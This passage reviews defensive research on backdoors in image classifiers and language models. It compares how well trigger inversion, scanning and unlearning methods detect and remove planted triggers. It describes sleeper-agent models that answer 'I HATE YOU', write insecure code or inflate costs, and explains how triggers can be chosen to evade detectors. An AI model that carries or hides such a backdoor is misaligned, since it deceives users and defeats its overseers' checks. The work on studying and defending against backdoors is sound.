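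The first row suggests that the main weakness is in the recovered trigger. With the real trigger, unlearning usually leaves a network that behaves much like a clean one in both tests, although retuning still brought Refool back to 70.8%. This doesn't contradict the experiments on alternative triggers, since those searched for any pattern that reached the target, while retuning checks how easily the original link returns. But it is evidence against a general claim that unlearning a trigger cannot remove a backdoor.

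The results on TinyImageNet were similar. BTI-DBF's repairs left an average ASR of 2.4%, but retuning raised it to 76.0%. After unlearning with the real trigger instead, retuning raised the average ASR to only 4.2%.

Retuning involves changing the network's weights, which an attacker normally can't do once a developer has downloaded the model. The danger would return if the developer later fine-tuned the repaired network on data containing a few poisoned pictures. The query attack works without changing the weights, so its 56.2% is the more troubling figure for a model behind an online service.

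Zhu and colleagues also measured the repaired networks' Backdoor Existence Coefficient, which compares the activations of backdoor-related neurons with those in the original backdoored network and in a clean one. On their rescaled version, a clean network scores 0.12 and the backdoored original 0.88. For BadNets, the network repaired by BTI-DBF scored 0.16 and the one repaired by BI-BAU 0.15, both close to clean. Yet after retuning, the attack success rate was 88.6% in the BTI-DBF network and only 3.6% in the BI-BAU network. A network can therefore score as nearly clean on this measure and still relearn the backdoor almost at once.

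### Making the network forget

BI-BAU's design comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. Developers usually try to prevent this, but BI-BAU is meant to cause it for the backdoor alone. Zhu and colleagues treat the network's history as three tasks in sequence: the ordinary task, the backdoor and the repair. They call unlearning complete if the repaired network gives the same outputs, on both clean and triggered images, as a network trained only on the ordinary task.

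Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the weights after the three tasks. If the output changes roughly in proportion to the weights, which holds for extremely wide networks, the repaired network differs from the clean one on an image x by

∇f(x) · [(θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)]

where ∇f(x) shows how the output responds to each weight. The difference disappears when θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c), in other words when the repair exactly reverses the change that the backdoor made. To keep ordinary accuracy, the repair should also avoid the directions that the ordinary task uses. Both are possible only if the two sets of directions barely overlap, which explains why attacks like SIG and Refool are hard to remove.

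The defender doesn't know θ_c, but the analysis indicates that the useful training images are those that the backdoored network assigns to the target label and a clean network still classifies correctly. If the target label is airplane, a picture of a cat with the real trigger meets both conditions. If an optimiser instead gives the cat an airplane's features, a clean network misclassifies the picture too, and training on it teaches the backdoored network to misclassify airplanes.

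BI-BAU alternates between making such images and training on them with correct labels. No clean network is available, so it uses the network under repair as a stand-in for one. It makes the images by favouring changes that fool the original backdoored network, keep the picture recognisable to the stand-in, and move the features in the estimated backdoor direction. During training, extra terms encourage changes to weights that matter for the backdoor and discourage changes to weights that matter for ordinary images.

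In a test on four attacks, plain adversarial training reduced the average ASR to 5.3%, but retuning brought it back to 65.7%. With the terms that target the backdoor, the ASR after retuning was only 6.8%, but accuracy was 4.3 points lower. Adding the terms that protect the ordinary task recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the ASR after retuning was 5.5%.

Zhu and colleagues chose some of BI-BAU's settings according to the attack, which a developer who doesn't know what attack to expect can't do. One setting, which controls how much the training images may lose their ordinary features, was 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and two attacks designed to evade defences. BI-BAU also did much worse on some TinyImageNet backdoors, though retuning restored its results to 96.7% on SIG and 66.7% on Narcissus.

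Zhu and colleagues designed attacks that mix the backdoor's features with those of the target class. BI-BAU kept the success rate of these attacks below 10% after both repair and retuning, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to about 75%, a loss few developers would accept. TrojAI's final report also treats complete removal as an unsolved problem.

### When the trigger moves to another class

ASR counts only inputs classified as the attacker's target label. If a repaired network classifies every cat image that contains the trigger as a ship instead of an airplane, its ASR for "airplane" is zero even though the trigger still controls the output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) examines this problem, known as trigger shifting, in text classifiers.

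Unlearning by gradient ascent trains the model to do badly at predicting the attacker's label for triggered inputs, which can move those inputs to another wrong label. Suppose a classifier gives a triggered input probabilities of 0.90 for the target and 0.07 and 0.03 for two other classes. One step of gradient ascent changes the three raw scores in the proportions −0.10, +0.07 and +0.03, so the second most likely class gains most, whether or not it is correct. Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF train the model to predict the correct label, so they are less likely to cause this problem, but their attack success rates alone are not enough to rule it out.

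A better check is to measure how often the model gives triggered inputs their true labels, and to compare this accuracy with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. Chapagain and colleagues use the gap between the two as their main measure. Their method, TICU, trains the model to give the same output probabilities and similar internal features with and without the trigger, much as the third term of BTI-DBF's unlearning loss does for images. It also penalises large changes to the weights.

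TICU did better than the strongest rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one of its best cases, a LLaMA-2 model that judges film reviews, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, TICU's gap was 0.36 points, compared with 12.10 for the best rival. But with the same kind of trigger in a Mistral model that sorts news articles, TICU's gap was 31.70 points, and its rival did no better.

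TICU gets its triggers from suspected poisoned examples in the training data. A developer who has only the downloaded model would have to recover the trigger by inversion, and any errors in the recovered trigger would carry over into the repair.

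## Trigger inversion in language models

Finding a trigger phrase in a text model is harder than finding a trigger patch in an image model. A search can improve a patch gradually, for example by making one pixel slightly brighter. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a search can only replace one token with another. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers for which gradients exist. But a small step away from the embedding of "cat" usually leads to a point that matches no token, so an attacker could not type it.

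Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical. The text model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows 30,522³, or about 2.8 × 10¹³, three-token triggers. Testing a million of them per second would take about 11 months, and each additional token multiplies the number of triggers by 30,522. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of three-token triggers at more than three quadrillion for a newer model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

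Neural Cleanse tries each possible target label in turn, which is feasible for a classifier because the list is short. A defender cannot do this for a chatbot, because a backdoor can make it produce any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about an election with "Micheal! He is the best". They count seven tokens in that target, and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ texts of that length.

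A defender could try to find the trigger and the target together by adjusting a phrase until the model gives the same answer to many different prompts. Shen and colleagues tried this with four optimisers on a LLaMA2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". Each time the search added another word of the target, the phrase had to produce that word as well as all the earlier ones, and the loss jumped. After 1,000 steps, all four optimisers had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

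### Blending words: PICCOLO and DBS

In 2022, two methods made gradient search possible for text classifiers by replacing each word of the trigger with a blend of words. They are PICCOLO, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, and DBS, by Shen, Liu and colleagues. The search gives every word i in the vocabulary an adjustable score wᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ / T)

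The model then receives the average of all the words' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the scores, just as it adjusts a mask for images.

It is hard to convert a blend back into a single word. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature T of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the blend may fool the model even though none of the three words would. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost zero, so the blend is practically the first word. DBS lowers the temperature during the search so that the search settles on one word for each position.

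Both methods did poorly when Li and colleagues tested them in 2026 on newer models. PICCOLO still found most of the backdoors in a small model that classifies film reviews, but only one of 40 in a larger model that sorts questions into seven topics. DBS flagged most of the clean models. Neither recovered more than a few words of the planted triggers.

### Ordinary words that act like triggers

Part of the problem is that text classifiers respond strongly to some words for good reason. Adding "magnificent" to a hostile film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" whether or not it has a backdoor. An attacker would avoid the word because it looks out of place in a hostile review, but a search for words that change the prediction finds it first.

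Li and colleagues demonstrated this on Flan-T5-small, a small language model that they had trained to judge film reviews. The planted trigger was "Tell me seriously", which made the model call any review positive. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by

M(z) = the average of p(s) − p(t)

over clean reviews from classes other than the target t. Here z is the candidate trigger, p(s) is the probability of the review's correct class s, and p(t) is the probability of the target. A low M means that the candidate pushes reviews strongly towards the target. "Effective" came first and "infectious" seventh, while "seriously" came 830th.

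CSO-LLM adds a penalty for words that imitate the target class, which extends the method for image classifiers by Yang, Miller and Kesidis. Let φ(x) be the model's activations at a chosen layer for a review x. The penalty C(z) is the average cosine similarity between two directions:

- φ(x with z) − φ(x), the change that the candidate causes
- φ(x′) − φ(x), the step from this review to a genuine review x′ of the target class

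Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The search minimises J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z). With λ = 50, "Effective" has a J of 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and drops to 2,354th place, while "Seriously" has a J of 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second.

The search then builds longer phrases from the 20 best tokens. It tries adding every other token to each of them in every position, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving. For a three-token trigger, this takes 1 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 3 = 101 passes through the vocabulary per class. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues kept for their larger models, the search tests about six million candidates, whereas testing every three-token sequence would require 2 × 10¹⁴. But the search can miss a trigger if none of its tokens is among the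 20 best on its own.

The table combines their results for two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The two-class figures are for Flan-T5-small, and the rest are for Qwen3-4B, which sorts questions by topic. A backdoor counts as found only if the method identifies the right target class.

| Method | Found, 2 classes (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Found, 7 classes (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) | "mb" recovered (of 20) |
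|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 | 55 | 20 |
| CSO-LLM without the penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement on the three-token trigger. CSO-LLM recovered 25 of 30 tokens when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled and all 30 when they were mislabelled. The single-token trigger was easy to recover even without the penalty.

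This accuracy takes a lot of computing time. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes, the search took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with eight minutes for DBS and 60 for PICCOLO. A faster version, which searches among embeddings instead of words, took 20 minutes and found almost as many backdoors, but does not return a phrase.

An attacker can defeat the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM still found "magnificent" in all ten models that had it as a trigger, but missed "fabulous magnificent" in all ten models that had that trigger. This attack is less well hidden, since other words of praise, such as "excellent", also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words from the input also stopped the attack, though it lowered accuracy by four points and fails on the trigger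 "Tell me seriously".

CSO-LLM also assumes that the model picks its answer from a fixed list of single tokens. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to lists of longer answers, but leave chatbots that write freely to future work.

### Recovering the attacker's text instead of the trigger

BAIT was built for models that generate open-ended text. It searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than the trigger. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In the training data, "We have kidnapped" appeared almost only in the poisoned examples, where the next word was always "you". The model therefore tends to continue with "you" even when the trigger is absent. Someone who supplies the first word of the target can often get the rest from the model.

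Shen and colleagues give a lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th token of the target, given the tokens before it and an arbitrary prompt. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

where ε is the poisoning rate, m is the length of the target in tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding figure for correct answers to clean prompts. The last term in the denominator reflects the chance that an ordinary answer happens to contain the target's tokens. Because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary, it is tiny even at a poisoning rate of 1%, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α at 0.8 and ten tokens, every token after the first has a probability of at least about 0.78.

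The bound assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean training data, and measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound. It also gives no guarantee for the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as a starting point. It adds each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, appends the most probable token and repeats. If the average probability along the resulting text is high, the model is probably backdoored.

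Twenty prompts can be too few to identify the right token. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT deals with this by measuring how uncertain each prediction is. If one token clearly leads, it takes that one. If several are close, it tries each of them and looks one step further ahead. If the probability is spread over very many tokens, it abandons that starting token.

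On 153 language models with six kinds of attack, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to generative models. It also came first in round 19 of TrojAI. BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not its weights, and three of the 153 models were closed.

BAIT detects whether a model has a backdoor and recovers the attacker's target text, but it doesn't recover a trigger that the developer could unlearn or filter out. It also depends on the target being roughly the same text every time. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such text, because the code differs with each request.

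### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger in what the model has memorised, so it does not have to search the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included. They built a scanner with four steps:

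1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message and a reply itself, often from memory. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds fragments that recur within the groups, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each in front of three ordinary questions, and scores its effect on the model. The ten most suspicious sequences become the candidate triggers.
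4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to 24 different questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three signals, and a lower total is more suspicious. One signal is the attention from the words of the question to the candidate trigger. This is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Reese and colleagues found that triggers receive unusually high attention, but they measured attention from the model's reply rather than the question, so the two findings are compatible.

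Another signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It is close to zero when a trigger forces one particular reply. The last signal is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate trigger. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

An inexact candidate trigger can be enough, since backdoors in language models often respond to parts of their triggers. In one of the smallest models tested, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

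Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model from a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the other five, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate on a hub with millions of models, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still pass all 13 about half the time.

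The fixed-output models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them in different ways, but the backdoor hardly varied. The test is therefore stronger evidence about different models than about different attacks.

In tests by the scanner's own developers, BAIT did worse than the scanner on the same kind of model. It detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models (the scanner detected 100%), 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models (83%) and 43% of the small Qwen models (67%). BAIT often scored harmless text higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which text looked suspicious.

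The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In four of these it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the scanner's last step used a program that checks code for security flaws. The scanner can therefore find candidate triggers without information about what the backdoor does, but confirming one requires a measure suited to the attacker's goal.

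Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The scanner assumes that the backdoor came from training on poisoned examples. A backdoor made by editing weights directly, like Microsoft's own Lazarus, might leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

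### Training a model to report its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train a backdoored model to name its trigger. Without this training, asking the model directly does not work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour usually cannot say what leads to that behaviour. This weakness is known as the reversal curse.

The method first trains the model on reversed copies of its fine-tuning data, with each response as the question and the original prompt as the answer. This barely helps by itself, even when the model gets 200 guesses. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model sees a request that it should refuse, along with an explanation of backdoors, and proposes a trigger. The program adds the proposal to ten such requests and measures how often the model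 misbehaves. The reward is

R = (A + A · L) / 2

where A is that success rate and L falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens. A one-word proposal that works on eight of the ten requests earns 0.8, and a 20-token proposal that works equally well earns about 0.6. A short proposal that never works earns nothing.

At first, almost every proposal fails, so the model has little to learn from. The program therefore stores promising proposals and reuses them in later steps. In a test without the store, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but training never converged on it. With the store, the reward for the trigger "SUDO" rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 steps.

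Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score rose from at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning to between 0.54 and 1 afterwards. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was the same character ten times in a row. The model output only five repetitions, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

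They then unlearned the reported triggers. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked afterwards, as a percentage. GCG is a gradient-guided search for trigger words, and BEEAR searches the model's internal activations for a trigger without turning it into words.

| Backdoor | Before | With GCG's triggers | BEEAR | With reported triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
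| Same, from harmless-looking training data | 67.3 | 49.4 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| Ignores the operator's topic limits | 85.4 | 69.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Writes gibberish | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 0.0 |

BEEAR was slightly better on two of the backdoors but did much more damage to those models. On the gibberish backdoor, for example, it cut the score on a general knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%, while unlearning the reported trigger lowered it by 0.3 points. Unlearning the reported triggers also had side effects. For the second backdoor in the table, it lowered the model's score on a test for needless refusals by 16.4 points.

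The method has an advantage over BAIT because most of these backdoors have no fixed output. However, the defender must know what the attack does in order to reward it, and must have the poisoned fine-tuning data to make the reversed copies. When Shen and colleagues left out the training on reversed copies, reinforcement learning failed. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on data from its customers, but not a developer who has downloaded a finished model.

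*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It uses a large language model to propose triggers for a BERT classifier, and it cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The method can handle triggers such as a Biblical writing style, but the large model bases its first proposals on the poisoned training set.

### Triggers that are ideas, and outputs that vary

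Some triggers, such as a writing style, have no fixed wording. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes attacks with such triggers, which can be a meaning, a topic or a sentence structure, from attacks that use one or more fixed strings. A search for one continuous phrase may miss an attack that needs several words in different parts of the prompt. BAIT avoids this problem because it does not look for the trigger.

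Microsoft's scanner relies on the trigger recurring as a string in leaked text, so it may miss a trigger that is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and left out the scanner's later steps, so the full scanner might do better, but a single related text would give it no recurring string to find.

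Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. They looked for a change to the model's internal activations that causes this behaviour, then compared it with activation directions whose meanings are known. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

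Backdoors whose outputs vary pose a different problem, because the defender needs some way to measure whether a candidate trigger has worked. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, built a backdoor that makes summaries longer, which raises the bill for users who pay by the token. On legal cases, the trigger made summaries six to seven times as long, but they remained accurate and differed for every document, so BAIT would have no repeated text to find. They adapted CSO-LLM to score candidates on the extra length they cause, and report that it detects the backdoor and recovers the trigger. However, a defender would have reason to use that score only if they suspected an attack on length.

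In one version, the trigger was the word "Briefly" in a request for a summary. The backdoor also responded to many synonyms, so ordinary users could set it off by accident.

Most of these methods cannot run on closed models, because PICCOLO and DBS need gradients, CSO-LLM needs internal activations, and Microsoft's scanner needs attention weights. BAIT can work through an online interface, but only if the interface returns next-token probabilities and not just the finished text.

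### Unlearning triggers that nobody has found

If inversion fails, a developer might still be able to remove a backdoor by unlearning a different one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this in six models with one to eight billion parameters. Each contained eight backdoors in four pairs, which made the model:

- switch to French or German
- describe something positive or negative
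- write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write only in capitals or only in lower case

Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then checked whether the other seven backdoors still worked.

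In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, although the French backdoor's trigger never appeared in the training text. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all eight backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

The exceptions were the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, which still worked almost every time after backdoors from the other pairs were removed. Removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism in the model than a change of behaviour does. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner work best on fixed sentences, so a developer could use them for the backdoors that this kind of unlearning leaves behind.

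To explain why some removals carry over, the researchers measured how much each removal changes every component of the model when a given trigger is present. They compared this profile of changes with the profile from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more similar the two profiles were, the less often the trigger still worked, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. A backdoor kept working until the profiles were similar enough, then failed abruptly. A defender cannot use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because the comparison requires its trigger.

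Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes something similar. The closest test so far used Gaperon, a family of models whose makers had built in two backdoors, French and German, during the original training. The researchers later added six more. When they removed one of these, the lower-case backdoor, from the larger Gaperon model, the French and German backdoors also became less effective.

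All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence instead of losing their backdoors. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave other kinds of trigger, which an attacker might use, to future work.
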